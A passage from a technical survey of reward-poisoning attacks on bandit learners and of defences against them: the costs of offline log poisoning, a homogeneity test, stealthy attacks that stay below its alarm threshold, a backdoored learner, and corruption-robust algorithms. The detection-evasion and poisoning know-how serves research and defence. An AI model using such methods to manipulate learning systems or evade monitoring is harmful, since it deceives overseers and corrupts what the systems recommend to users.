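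Suppose the target's mean is at the reward floor, the worst case for the attacker, and the genuine log is negligible. The attacker chooses a height $\rho$, keeps the target's average at least $\rho$ above the floor for the whole run, and keeps every rival's index below that level.

To raise the target, the attacker adds $n_K$ records with the highest valid reward. After launch, genuine ratings at the floor dilute them, and by the end there are almost $T$ of these. If $R = r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ is the range of valid rewards, the target's average is then about $n_K R/T$ above the floor, so the attacker needs

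$$n_K \approx \frac{T\rho}{R}.$$

To hold a rival down, the attacker adds records with the lowest valid reward. These can bring the rival's average close to the floor but not below it, and the exploration bonus comes on top. The bonus at the end of the run, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N_i}$, must be at most $\rho$, which takes $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ records. (Both conditions are hardest to meet in the last round, when dilution is greatest and the bonus is largest, so an attacker who meets them there has met them throughout.) The total cost is about

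$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

Raising $\rho$ by 1% adds 1% to the first term and saves about 2% of the second. At the minimum these amounts are equal, so the first term must be twice the second. Two thirds of the fake records therefore praise the target and one third criticise the rivals. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\rho^\star = \left(18\,(K-1)\,R\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\log T}{T}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \Lambda_T = \frac{3T\rho^\star}{2R},$$

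where $\Lambda_T$ is the minimum total. For fixed $\sigma$ and $R$ it is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, a vanishing share of $T$.

Promoting the target works here because $\rho^\star$ shrinks as $T$ grows. The target needs only a slight lead, provided that the attacker has given the rivals enough bad ratings to make their exploration bonuses smaller than that lead. Promotion looked hopeless for the attacker of Jun and colleagues, since keeping an average too high by a fixed amount requires changing the rewards by a fixed amount per round.

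### When is promotion necessary?

Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack of this kind can beat $\Lambda_T$ by more than a vanishing fraction if the target is close enough to the floor. The argument looks at the last round. If UCB still chooses the target, then the target's index, which we can write as $r_{\min} + \rho$, is at least as high as every rival's. No rival's average is below the floor, so every rival's bonus is at most $\rho$. This forces the number of fakes for rivals, $M$, to be at least about $9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T/\rho^2$. The target has almost $T$ genuine ratings near the floor by then, so its index can be that high only if $n_K$ is at least about $T\rho/R$. Eliminating $\rho$ gives

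$$n_K^2 M \ \ge\ \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)T^2\log T}{R^2} \ =\ \frac{4}{27}\Lambda_T^3,$$

up to a factor that tends to 1. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, applied to $n_K/2$, $n_K/2$ and $M$, the left side is at most $\tfrac{4}{27}(n_K + M)^3$. The total is therefore at least $\Lambda_T$, and it can come close to $\Lambda_T$ only if $n_K$ is close to $2M$.

An attacker might accept a few rounds in which UCB chooses a rival. The two-thirds share still holds if the number of such rounds is small compared with $\Lambda_T$. If the number is of the same order as $\Lambda_T$, and the attacker's cost is at most a fixed multiple of $\Lambda_T$, the target must still receive a share of the fakes that does not shrink to zero.

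"Close enough to the floor" means that the target height $h$ is small compared with $(K\log T/T)^{1/3}$. With ten arms and a million rounds this is 0.052, so the theorem covers only options that hardly anyone likes. For higher targets, the lower bound on the cost is of order $K\log T/h^2$. An attacker who knows $h$ can achieve that order with bad ratings of the rivals alone, though the published construction adds one token record for the target. Zeng and colleagues suggest that their result reflects the real trade in five-star reviews, but it would explain that trade only for sellers whose products were near the bottom of the scale. Even those sellers should spend a third of their effort on bad reviews of competitors.

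### A vanishing share can be large

For clicks, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $R = 1$, ten arms and a million rounds, the formulas give $\rho^\star \approx 0.0824$ and

$$\Lambda_T = 1.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0824 \approx 124{,}000 .$$

About 82,000 of these records promote the target, and each rival gets about 4,600 bad ones. The exact construction, which also accounts for five genuine records per arm, comes to about 126,000 records.

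That is over 12% of the horizon. The share would be about a quarter at 100,000 rounds, and it falls slowly as the horizon grows. At a billion rounds, the attack would still need 1.4%, or 14 million fake records. The attack meets the definition of success, but few attackers could supply so many fake records.

### How much the attacker can be sure of

All of this assumes a target at the floor. A target higher up needs less help, but the attacker has to know that it is higher up, and the only evidence is the genuine part of the log. Zeng and colleagues' attacker relies on a *certified height*, the height above the floor that the target's genuine average will keep for the rest of the run with high probability:

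$$\underline{h} = \max\left\{0,\ \hat\mu_K - 2\beta(N_K) - r_{\min}\right\}.$$

If $\underline h$ is above $\rho^\star$, the attacker uses $\underline h$ as the threshold, up to half the reward range, and does not need to promote the target. Otherwise, the attacker uses $\rho^\star$ as the threshold and makes up the difference with fake positive feedback for the target.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and five genuine ratings, $2\beta(5) \approx 1.97$, almost twice the width of the scale. The certified height is therefore zero even if all five ratings are perfect. It would take 27 perfect ratings to raise it above zero, or about 410 ratings for a target with an average of 0.3.

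This uncertainty greatly increases the number of fake records the attacker needs. If the target's mean is 0.3 and the attacker knows it, about 3,100 fake zeros are enough to take control, because the rivals' bonuses only have to fall below 0.3. An attacker who has five genuine records and wants a guarantee must add 126,000. With the less noisy ratings of the running example, where $\sigma = 0.1$, the two figures are about 210 and 43,000. The proven bounds differ for the same reason, since the upper bound depends on the certified height and the lower bound on the true one. They agree only when the target is near the floor or the attacker can certify a fixed fraction of its true height.

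An attacker who can watch the learner can wait for more genuine ratings of the target, but one who acts only before launch cannot. This attacker could take a chance on 3,100 records, but if the target's mean turned out to be 0.05, UCB would return to the rivals partway through the run and the attacker could not correct this.

### The MovieLens experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings from MovieLens-25M and again turned them into yes-or-no rewards, counting four stars or more as positive. The target was *Glitter*, which had the lowest mean reward above zero, with 11 positive ratings out of 669. The other arms were the most-rated of the remaining films. Each arm had five genuine records, and $\sigma$ was 0.5.

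UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every repetition and for every horizon and number of films tested. As $T$ grew, the cost approached $\Lambda_T$ and the target's share of the fakes approached two thirds, as predicted.

The baseline, *Clipped Suppression*, is an online attack that sets a rival's reward to zero whenever UCB pulls it. With ten films and a million rounds, UCB still chose rivals nearly half the time, and the attacker had to falsify the reward in each of those rounds. A rival with only zero rewards has an average just 0.016 below *Glitter*'s, so when the indices are set equal at the end of the run, the UCB formula predicts about 480,000 rounds on rivals in total. The offline attack needs only about a quarter as many false records.

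The comparison depends heavily on the choice of target, however. If the target's mean were 0.3, the baseline's cost would be about 3,000 by the same calculation, while the cost for the offline attacker with five genuine records per film would still be 126,000. The experiment therefore supports the theory for films that almost nobody likes, but it doesn't show that acting before launch generally has a lower cost.

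The comparison with Xu and colleagues, whose attacker also works without watching the learner, has a similar limitation. Their attack needs a number of zeros per arm that grows like $1/h^2$. For *Glitter*, the UCB formula requires about 115,000 per film, or more than a million for all ten. Zeng and colleagues left out the settings where Xu's attack would have used up the whole horizon. Close to the floor, Xu's attack also failed to make UCB choose the target in every round. The new attack works even with a target at the floor because its tens of thousands of top ratings are enough to withstand the dilution.

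Thompson sampling leads to the same trade-off, since the spread of its draws also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_i}$. For ten arms and a million rounds, the leading term is about 161,000 records, whatever $\sigma$ is, again split two to one. In the experiments, the attack needed less manipulation than Clipped Suppression except with the fewest arms, where Clipped Suppression still let through some pulls of rival arms.

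ε-greedy is different because bad ratings don't reduce its random exploration. The attacker has to prepare for a fixed number $B$ of later pulls of each rival, all of which might return the highest reward. Keeping the rival's average within $\rho$ of the floor then takes about $RB/\rho$ fakes, so this cost falls like $1/\rho$ instead of $1/\rho^2$, and the best split is half and half. With exploration probability $\min\{1, K/t\}$ and a log consisting entirely of fakes, the total is about 31,000 for ten arms and a million rounds. A similar construction works for any suppression-bounded learner, the class that Zeng and colleagues defined in their first paper, if the later pulls of rivals are a vanishing share of $T$.

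### Larger logs and less trusting learners

The cost bounds assume that the number of genuine records per arm stays constant as $T$ grows. In the MovieLens setting with ten films, the log would hold 50 genuine records and roughly 126,000 fake ones, and a company that checked the log's size would almost certainly notice the difference. Zeng and colleagues leave larger logs to future work, but their guarantee for UCB does not depend on the size of the log, so the cost of their construction can be calculated for larger logs too. The table gives this cost for ten restaurants, a million rounds and $\sigma = 0.5$, when the log's averages equal the true means of 0.3 for the target and 0.5 for each rival.

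| Genuine records per restaurant | Certified height of target | Fakes for target | Fakes per rival | All fakes | Share of log that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 89,800 | 4,070 | 126,000 | 99.96% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 9,220 | 83,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 1 | 15,000 | 135,000 | 57% |

The attacker needs fewer fake ratings with a medium-sized log, because the attacker can learn from it that the target is well above the floor. The number rises again with a larger log, since the fakes have to outweigh the rivals' good ratings. In all three cases, most of the log is fake.

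The other main assumption is that the learner trusts the whole log. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, show a drawback of distrusting it. Without outside information about how wrong the log might be, no learner can both benefit from a good log and match ordinary UCB with a bad one. The argument compares two worlds with identical logs, in which arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2. In the first world the log is right, and in the second arm 2 is actually better. A learner that uses the log to beat ordinary UCB in the first world must pull arm 2 very rarely. It then can't tell when it is in the second world, where its regret grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The result holds even if the log is infinitely long.

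Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, takes that information as an input: a bound $V_i$ on the difference between arm $i$'s mean in the log and its true mean. It computes one index from the online rewards alone and another from all the data, with $V_i$ added in proportion to the log's weight, and uses the lower of the two. (*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) applies a similar double check to the problem of finding the best arm.)

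Cheung and Lyu meant the rule for ordinary differences between past and present data, such as when American sales figures are used for a launch in Singapore. Against this attack, it would make the 90,000 top ratings almost useless, because fake praise in the log can't lift the target's index above what its online ratings support. Fake criticism would still work if $V_i$ were too small. With $V_i = 0.05$, a rival with 4,000 fake zeros would stay below a target with a mean of 0.3. To protect a restaurant whose true mean is 0.5 and whose log is nearly all zeros, the company would have to set $V_i$ to about 0.5. With an allowance that large on a scale from 0 to 1, even an honest log would save the learner little exploration.

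## Can the learner detect the manipulation?

When an attacker adds fake ratings to a restaurant with a long genuine record, the restaurant's average rating moves further than chance would explain. A learner can check for this using only the ratings it already has. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2024) turned this idea into a test that runs alongside any bandit algorithm, and worked out which attacks can avoid it.

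### The homogeneity test

A test of homogeneity checks whether a series of measurements all come from the same distribution. (Wang and colleagues take the idea from a 1982 paper on rainfall records.) In their version, the learner puts an interval around an arm's average after every reward:

$$\left(\hat\mu_i(n) - \beta(n),\ \hat\mu_i(n) + \beta(n)\right), \qquad n = 1, 2, \dots, N_i .$$

The learner raises an alarm as soon as the intervals for any one arm have no point in common. This happens exactly when two of that arm's averages, after $m$ and $n$ rewards, differ by at least $\beta(m) + \beta(n)$. The learner therefore only needs to store two numbers per arm, the highest lower endpoint and the lowest upper endpoint so far.

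The guarantee behind $\beta$ fails with probability below $\delta$. When it holds and nobody is attacking, each arm's true mean lies in all of that arm's intervals, so the intervals share a point and there is no alarm. The probability of any false alarm, over all arms and rounds, is so at most $\delta$, or 5% in the running example. The real rate is lower, because an interval can miss the mean and still overlap all the others.

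Narrower intervals would make the test more sensitive. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive intervals that also hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. If the learner splits $\delta$ evenly over the ten restaurants, their simplest formula gives a radius of about 0.025 after 346 ratings, compared with 0.032 for $\beta$.

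### Why the attack on UCB sets off the alarm

The test detects the UCB attack of Jun and colleagues almost immediately. In the worked example, a rival's first rating is a genuine 0.5, which gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.86. The attacker then alters the second rating so that the average becomes −0.48. Since $\beta(2) \approx 0.28$, the new interval runs from −0.76 to −0.20. The two intervals don't overlap, so the test detects the attack in round 11, the first round in which the attacker changes anything.

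Most of this drop comes from the attacker's $2\beta(N_K)$ allowance for noise, which lowers the rival's average by an extra 0.72. With a margin of 0.06, the alarm sounds on the second pull of any rival whose first rating was no more than 0.14 below the target's, so even a restaurant slightly worse than the target would set it off.

Wang and colleagues simulated this attack with 10 arms for 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms for 20,000. The rewards were normally distributed with $\sigma = 0.1$, and $\delta$ was 0.05. They varied the gap between the first arm and the target from $\beta(1)/8$ to $64\beta(1)$. The test detected the attack with high probability, and the number of arms and rounds made almost no difference. With UCB, it usually detected the attack just after the learner had tried every arm once. With ε-greedy, the timing varied more, partly because they set $c = 500$, which makes the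 learner choose at random for the first 5,000 of the 10,000 rounds.

### How much an undetected attacker can achieve

Suppose the attacker wants to avoid the alarm. Let $r_1$ be the first reward on record for arm 1, the arm that the learner pulls first, and assume that it isn't the target. To stay undetected, the attacker must keep every later average of arm 1 above

$$r_1 - \beta(1) - \beta(N_1).$$

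UCB's exploration bonus for arm 1 is larger than $\beta(N_1)$ after the first few rounds (from round 14 in the running example). Arm 1's index therefore stays above $r_1 - \beta(1)$ for the rest of the run, whatever the attacker does to its rewards.

Now let $s = r_1 - \beta(1) - \mu_K$ and suppose that $s$ is positive. UCB can choose the target only when the target's index is at least $s$ above its true mean. Falsified rewards, the exploration bonus and luck can each raise the index, and the proof allows $s/3$ for each. The result is that, with probability at least $1 - 1/T^3$, an undetected attacker with budget $C$ gets the target pulled at most

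$$N_K(T) \le \max\left\{\frac{3C}{s},\ \frac{81\sigma^2\log T}{s^2},\ \left(\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}\right)^{2/5}\right\}$$

times. The first two terms are the ones that Feng and colleagues found for a restaurant that can only promote itself, with $s$ in place of the gap. The test puts the attacker in much the same position, because lowering arm 1 far enough would set off the alarm.

If the rivals in the running example had a mean of 0.9 and the first rating were also 0.9, $s$ would be about 0.24. An undetected attacker with a budget below about 15 would then get the target at most 195 recommendations in a million rounds.

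For ε-greedy, Wang and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound under the same condition, $s > 0$. This learner has no bonus to offset $\beta(N_1)$, so the proof's argument applies only after random exploration has made that term small. In the same example with $c = 3$, the smallest value the theorem allows, the resulting constant is more than $10^{13}$, so the bound is useless at a million rounds.

The condition $s > 0$ is also hard to meet. In the running example, $\beta(1)$ is 0.36 and the gap is 0.2, so the first diner would have to give a rating above 0.66. With normal noise, this happens in about one run in twenty. For clicks, where $\sigma = 0.5$, $\beta(1)$ is 1.8. No click can exceed the target's mean by that much, so the theorem never applies to clicks.

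Wang and colleagues also use the bound to show when an attack that would otherwise almost always succeed gets caught. In a long enough run, this happens with probability about $1-p$ if arm 1's mean exceeds the target's by more than $\beta(1) + \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}$. In the running example with $p = 0.05$, the gap must be more than 0.6.

### A stealthy attack

If $r_1 - \mu_K$ is less than $\beta(1)$, an attacker can take control of either learner without being noticed. Wang and colleagues call an attack *stealthy* if the test detects it with probability at most $\delta$ in every environment.

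- For arm 1, the attacker leaves the first reward alone. After each later pull, the attacker brings the average down to $r_1 - \beta(1) - \beta(N_1)$, the lowest level that the test permits. (Strictly, the attacker must stop just above it.)
- For every other rival, the attacker lowers the first reward to far below $r_1$ and then subtracts the same amount from each later reward. This shifts all the arm's averages equally, so they agree with each other as well as genuine ones would.

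Under the attack, the number of times UCB pulls the rivals grows logarithmically in $T$. With a first rating of 0.5 in the running example, suitable settings limit the rivals to about 540 of the million rounds, with probability close to 0.95. But the attack again needs impossible ratings: about −0.78 for arm 1's second rating and about −1.10 for the other rivals' first ratings.

In the simulations, which had no limits on rewards, the stealthy attack ran undetected to the end, while the test stopped the older attack early. Wang and colleagues also found that target pulls grew linearly when $r_1 - \mu_K$ was 20% below $\beta(1)$ and that the attack failed when the difference was 20% above $\beta(1)$, as the theorems predict.

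### Attacks that begin with the first reward

Wang and colleagues' model lets the attacker alter any reward, including the first, which they describe as outside anyone's control. The $r_1$ in the theorem is the recorded reward, so an attacker who falsifies it can ensure that the condition $s > 0$ fails. But the attacker hasn't yet seen a reward from the target and doesn't know how low to set $r_1$.

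When rewards can't go below zero, the attacker can set every reward from a rival arm to zero, as in the zeroing attack of Rangi and colleagues. Each rival's average is then always zero, so its confidence intervals always overlap and it never triggers the alarm.

A test that also checked the spread of the ratings would flag a restaurant whose ratings were all zeros. The attacker could evade this test by replacing the rivals' ratings with random draws from a distribution with a low mean. As in the oracle attack, the learner's records would then have the same distribution as in an honest problem where the target is the best arm. Therefore, any test that uses only the learner's choices and rewards, and has a false-alarm probability of at most $\delta$ in every honest problem, would detect this attack with probability at most $\delta$.

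### Do smaller batches or more varied ratings help?

An attacker who can only add fake records has less freedom, because the genuine ratings remain in the data. Wang and colleagues did not study this case, but their test is easy to apply to the running example. Under Simultaneous Injection, each rival has 346 genuine ratings averaging 0.5, with an interval from about 0.47 to 0.53. After the attacker adds about 640 zeros, the average is 0.175 and the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.20. The two intervals don't overlap, so the test would raise an alarm. It would already do so at the 50th zero, when the average had fallen only to 0.437.

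If the attacker splits the zeros into batches of ten, the test raises an alarm in the fifth batch. Waiting longer between batches doesn't help, because the learner keeps the highest lower end, 0.468, for the rest of the run. Varying the fake ratings doesn't help either. The test compares averages, so a mixture has the same effect as its mean, and UCB will keep recommending a rival whose average can't fall much below 0.468. Zeng and colleagues proposed small batches to avoid a different kind of check, anomaly detectors that react to a sudden flood of reviews. Their model includes neither kind of detector, and they leave anomaly detection and auditing of individual arms to future work.

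The attacker's best chance is to start early. The argument about $r_1$ also applies to later averages. After $n$ genuine ratings averaging 0.5, an undetected attacker can't push the rival's index below $0.5 - \beta(n)$. This limit is above the target's mean of 0.3 from the fifth rating onwards, so an attacker who hasn't started within about fifty rounds is too late. With clicks, the limit doesn't rise above the target's mean until each rival has 216 genuine ratings, so the attacker has about 2,000 rounds in which to start.

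If the attacker starts early, the test offers little protection. When each rival has a single genuine rating of 0.5, sixteen fake zeros for each are enough to stop UCB from choosing them for the rest of the million rounds. The test raises an alarm only at a rival's nineteenth fake zero, so the attacker can take control with 144 fake ratings in total and stay undetected.

If the first rating were 0.6 instead, the alarm would go off at the seventh zero, too soon for the attack to work. Milder ratings do help in this case. Adding 98 fake ratings averaging 0.18 would keep UCB away without setting off the alarm, but this requires about six times as many fake records.

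### Learners other than UCB

Wang and colleagues extend their limit to any learner that guarantees low regret whenever each arm's running averages stay close to its mean, whatever random choices the learner makes. If the alarm never sounds, every arm has some value that lies in all its intervals, so the record looks like a run without an attack on a bandit problem with those values as the means. If $r_1 - \mu_K$ exceeds $2\beta(1)$ and the attacker has not raised the target's average much, arm 1 is better than the target in that problem too, so the learner rarely pulls the target.

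UCB meets this definition, but Thompson sampling and ε-greedy don't, because their performance also depends on their own random draws. The paper has a separate theorem for ε-greedy but gives no such limit for Thompson sampling.

The paper also constructs a learner that the test cannot protect. In rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, this learner checks whether the reward exactly equals one of a set of prearranged numbers. It keeps choosing a particular arm while the rewards match, and switches permanently to UCB once one doesn't. Unaltered rewards are unlikely to match for long, so the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm stays logarithmic. An attacker who supplies the right numbers can make the learner pull the target in all but about $\log T$ rounds. The learner effectively contains a backdoor that nobody would build by accident, but it shows that low regret and a test that detects nothing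 are not enough to rule out an attack.

### What an alarm means, and what to do about it

A change in genuine ratings can also set off the alarm. Suppose diners become slightly stricter halfway through the run, and the mean of all nine rivals drops from 0.5 to 0.48. The alarm would sound about 210,000 rounds later. The 5% limit on false alarms doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the means never change.

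Statisticians use the same rule to find ordinary changes. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) starts a new sequence of intervals at every time step and declares a change when the intervals have no point in common. According to Howard and colleagues, an empty intersection in practice probably means that the measured quantity has drifted. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) repeats their warning that intersecting ordinary intervals isn't valid when the mean drifts.

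A learner that tolerates gradual change in the rewards may miss an attack that imitates it. In *Stochastic Bandits with Non-stationary Rewards*, Yang, Liu and Lai prove that attacks can succeed with small total changes to the rewards even when the true rewards vary over time, and they propose a defence for that setting.

Wang and colleagues leave open how a learner should respond to an alarm, although they mention restarting the reward estimates. Howard and colleagues describe a similar policy in commercial A/B testing, where the system discards its data after an empty intersection. They object that the experimenter can go from having a very precise estimate to knowing almost nothing in a single step.

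A restart does more harm when a bandit is under attack, because it recreates the early rounds, when the attacker is hardest to detect. In the running example, the attacker could trigger the alarm by posting 50 zeros for one well-established rival. If the learner then restarted all its estimates, another 144 zeros would be enough to take control, provided each rival's first new rating was about 0.5. The whole attack would need fewer than 200 fake ratings, compared with about 5,800 for Simultaneous Injection against a learner with no alarm.

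The learner could instead switch to an algorithm such as Exp3, which does not require rewards to follow a fixed distribution. But as Jun and colleagues point out, such algorithms are designed for settings where the observed reward is the real reward that the learner wants to maximise. Their guarantees would therefore apply to the falsified ratings, not to how much diners enjoyed their meals.

### Logs poisoned before monitoring starts

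The test depends on the order in which ratings arrive, and a log may not preserve it. In the attack of Zeng and colleagues on click data, each restaurant has 1,000 genuine records, and the attacker adds about 9,200 fake zeros per rival. If the fakes all come after the genuine records, a learner that replays the log will raise the alarm. If the log contains only totals, or the attacker can backdate the fakes and spread them evenly, each rival's average appears to have been about 0.05 all along. After launch, UCB never tries the rivals, so the alarm is not triggered.

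Fake praise is easier to detect, because the learner keeps choosing the arm that received it. With only five genuine records per restaurant, the attacker adds about 90,000 top ratings for the target. If the target's true mean is 0.3, genuine ratings pull its average down far enough to set off the alarm about 3,400 rounds after launch. Because the newest ratings are the genuine ones, a learner that responded to the alarm by discarding them would help the attacker.

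To uncover fake criticism, the learner would have to try the rivals even though they look bad, and average the new ratings separately. In the example with 1,000 genuine records, about 40 new ratings per rival, averaging 0.5, would be enough to contradict the log. Testing all nine rivals this way would take fewer than 400 rounds, but UCB would not do it unless programmed to.

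## What can be guaranteed if rewards are corrupted before the arm is chosen?

A learner can also limit the damage without detecting the attack, by choosing arms at random. This works against a weak attacker, who must falsify a round's rewards before the learner draws its arm. Suppose the learner draws one of ten restaurants at random in each of $N$ rounds, and the attacker wants to lower one restaurant's average rating by 0.2. A strong attacker lowers the rating only when the learner draws that restaurant, which uses a budget of about $0.02N$. A weak attacker has to lower it in every round, which uses $0.2N$, even though the learner never sees about nine tenths of the lowered ratings.

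More generally, suppose that the learner draws an arm with probability $q$ and the attacker spends $C$ on that arm, spread over $N$ rounds. The learner collects about $qN$ rewards from the arm, and they contain about $qC$ of corruption, so the average shifts by about

$$\frac{qC}{qN} = \frac{C}{N},$$

however small $q$ is. The learner can therefore keep sampling a bad-looking arm at a low rate without making its average any easier to falsify. (A strong attacker could shift the same average by $C/(qN)$.)

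### How ten false ratings can eliminate the best arm

Learners that don't randomise lack this protection. A simple example is *active arm elimination*, which pulls all the arms in rotation, puts a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, and permanently drops any arm whose interval lies entirely below another's. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an attacker who corrupts the first $O(\log T)$ rounds can make the algorithm drop the best arm.

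Suppose that one of the ten restaurants has a mean of 0.5, the other nine have a mean of 0.3, and the remaining numbers are as in the running example. The attacker changes each of the best restaurant's first ten ratings to zero, which uses a budget of 5. After ten passes through the restaurants, the confidence radius $\beta(10)$ is 0.149. The best restaurant's interval then ends at 0.149, while the others' begin at 0.151 if their ratings equal their means. The learner therefore drops the best restaurant in round 100 and loses 0.2 in every later round, almost 200,000 in total.

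UCB would at least return to the restaurant eventually. An elimination learner could restart in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* shows that restarting is enough if the attacker corrupts only the first $C$ rounds, as in the attack of Xu and colleagues. But an attacker who expected the restarts could repeat the ten zeros after each one. A million rounds would include only about 20 restarts, so this would take a budget of at most about 100.

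### Slow layers that see little corruption

Lykouris and colleagues instead run several copies of arm elimination in parallel. With two copies and a known budget $C$, the learner uses the slow copy with probability $1/C$ in each round and the fast copy otherwise. The attacker can't tell which copy will receive a false reward, so the slow copy receives a total corruption of about 1 on average. With probability $1-\delta$, it receives at most $\log(1/\delta) + 3$ while exploring, regardless of $C$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 6. Slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to account for this corruption. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

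If $C$ is unknown, the learner uses about $\log_2 T$ copies, called *layers*, and runs layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Every layer with $2^\ell \ge C$ receives little corruption, and each layer's eliminations also apply to all the faster ones. If a faster layer has dropped every arm, the learner uses an arm that survives in a slower layer. The expected regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \frac{KC + \log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log(KT).$$

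Without corruption, this guarantee is one logarithmic factor worse than UCB's. With corruption, $C$ is multiplied by $K/\Delta_i$ and a logarithm, because a reliable layer may take a long time to identify arm $i$ as inferior. The first reliable layer needs about $\log(KT)/\Delta_i^2$ pulls of each arm to do so. It runs about once every $C$ rounds and divides its pulls among up to $K$ arms, so this takes about $KC\log(KT)/\Delta_i^2$ rounds. The corrupted faster layers may choose arm $i$ in nearly all of those rounds, losing $\Delta_i$ each time.

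The wait is long even for the attack with a budget of 5. Layer 3, the first reliable layer, runs once in eight rounds. With the published interval widths, which allow for any rewards between 0 and 1, it needs about 2,800 ratings of each restaurant to distinguish 0.5 from 0.3, which takes about 224,000 rounds. Against a budget of 100, the first reliable layer would need 3.6 million rounds, more than the entire run. The faster layers might choose well in the meantime, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

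### Never giving up on an arm

The algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* is called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides the run into epochs of increasing length and never eliminates an arm. If $\hat\Delta_i$ is the gap that it estimated for arm $i$ in the previous epoch, it plans

$$n_i = \frac{\lambda}{\hat\Delta_i^2}, \qquad N_m = \sum_i n_i, \qquad \lambda = 1024\log\left(\frac{8K\log_2 T}{\delta}\right),$$

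and draws arm $i$ with probability $n_i/N_m$ in each of the $N_m$ rounds of epoch $m$. It then computes new averages from this epoch alone. Arm $i$'s new estimated gap is the difference between a cautious estimate of the best mean and arm $i$'s average, or $2^{-m}$ if that is larger. An arm that looks bad therefore still gets roughly $\lambda$ pulls in each epoch, enough to show that it is good once the corruption stops.

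Random draws now limit how far the attacker can shift each arm's average reward. If the total corruption in epoch $m$ is $C_m$, each average shifts by at most $2C_m/N_m$, apart from ordinary noise. To hide a gap of $\Delta_i$, the attacker therefore needs $C_m$ to be of order $\Delta_i N_m$. The next epoch may then contain up to $4N_m$ pulls of arm $i$, which add at most $4\Delta_i N_m$ to the regret, also of order $C_m$. The error then fades because later epochs use new data.

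Each unit of corruption thus causes at most a constant amount of regret per arm, with no division by the gap. Adding up over the arms gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, regret of order

$$KC + \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\log\left(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\right).$$

In BARBAR's regret bound, corruption is an additive term. When all the gaps are about $\sqrt{K/T}$, one of the hardest cases for any learner, BARBAR can tolerate a corruption budget $C$ of order $\sqrt{T/K}$ with almost no increase in the bound. The layered algorithm's bound gets worse even when $C$ is a constant.

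An attack can actually make BARBAR incur the factor $K$. Suppose that one arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0, and that the attacker uses the whole budget to make the good arm give 0 throughout one long epoch. All the arms then look equally good. BARBAR schedules about as many pulls for each of them as it had scheduled for the good arm alone, so the next epoch is about $K$ times as long as it would have been. Each of the $K-1$ bad arms gets on the order of $C$ pulls.

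### Fixed epochs and a simpler update

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor $K$ by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Their algorithm, BARBAT, gives arms that look bad the same number of pulls as BARBAR would, and gives all the remaining pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. Corruption can still change which arm gets the most pulls, but it can't make the next epoch longer. The total loss from the mistake is then of order $C_m$, instead of that amount for each arm. The surplus pulls may go to a bad arm by chance, so BARBAT lowers the permitted failure probability from epoch to epoch. Its expected regret is of order

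$$C + \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T\,\log(KT)}{\Delta_i} + \frac{K\log(1/\Delta)\log(K/\Delta)}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest positive gap.

Hu and Chen say this answers an open question from the BARBAR paper. They may not have been first, since *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) credits an earlier variant, CBARBAR, with a bound of the same order in $C$ and $T$.

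Liu and colleagues themselves study SAMBA, an existing algorithm that stores only a probability for each arm. When it draws an arm other than the current favourite and receives a reward $R$, it multiplies that arm's probability by $1 + \alpha R$, at the favourite's expense. When it draws the favourite, it lowers the other probabilities slightly. A false reward enters the calculation once, and later genuine rewards gradually undo its effect. The regret bound is of order

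$$\frac{K\log T}{\Delta} + \frac{C}{\Delta},$$

which saves a logarithmic factor but divides $C$ by the gap.

This bound requires a unique best arm and a step size $\alpha$ below $\Delta/(\mu^\star-\Delta)$, where $\mu^\star$ is the best mean. The learner therefore needs some idea of the smallest gap in advance. When the best mean is 0.5, the limit on $\alpha$ is 0.67 for a gap of 0.2 but only 0.04 for a gap of 0.02. Without corruption, the full bound contains $K\log T/(\alpha\Delta)$, so for small gaps the restriction on $\alpha$ adds roughly another factor of $1/\Delta$, which the order notation omits.

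### Algorithms built for any rewards

A third approach starts from algorithms such as Exp3, which don't assume that rewards follow a fixed distribution. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) designed one, Tsallis-INF, that also achieves logarithmic regret when rewards do follow fixed distributions, without the user having to specify which case applies.

Tsallis-INF works with losses, which are 1 minus the rewards, and keeps an estimated total loss $\hat L_i$ for every arm. When it draws arm $i$, which had probability $w_i$, it adds the observed loss divided by $w_i$. The division makes up for the rounds in which it didn't see the arm's loss, so the estimate is right on average. The next probabilities are

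$$w_i = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\hat L_i - x)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t},$$

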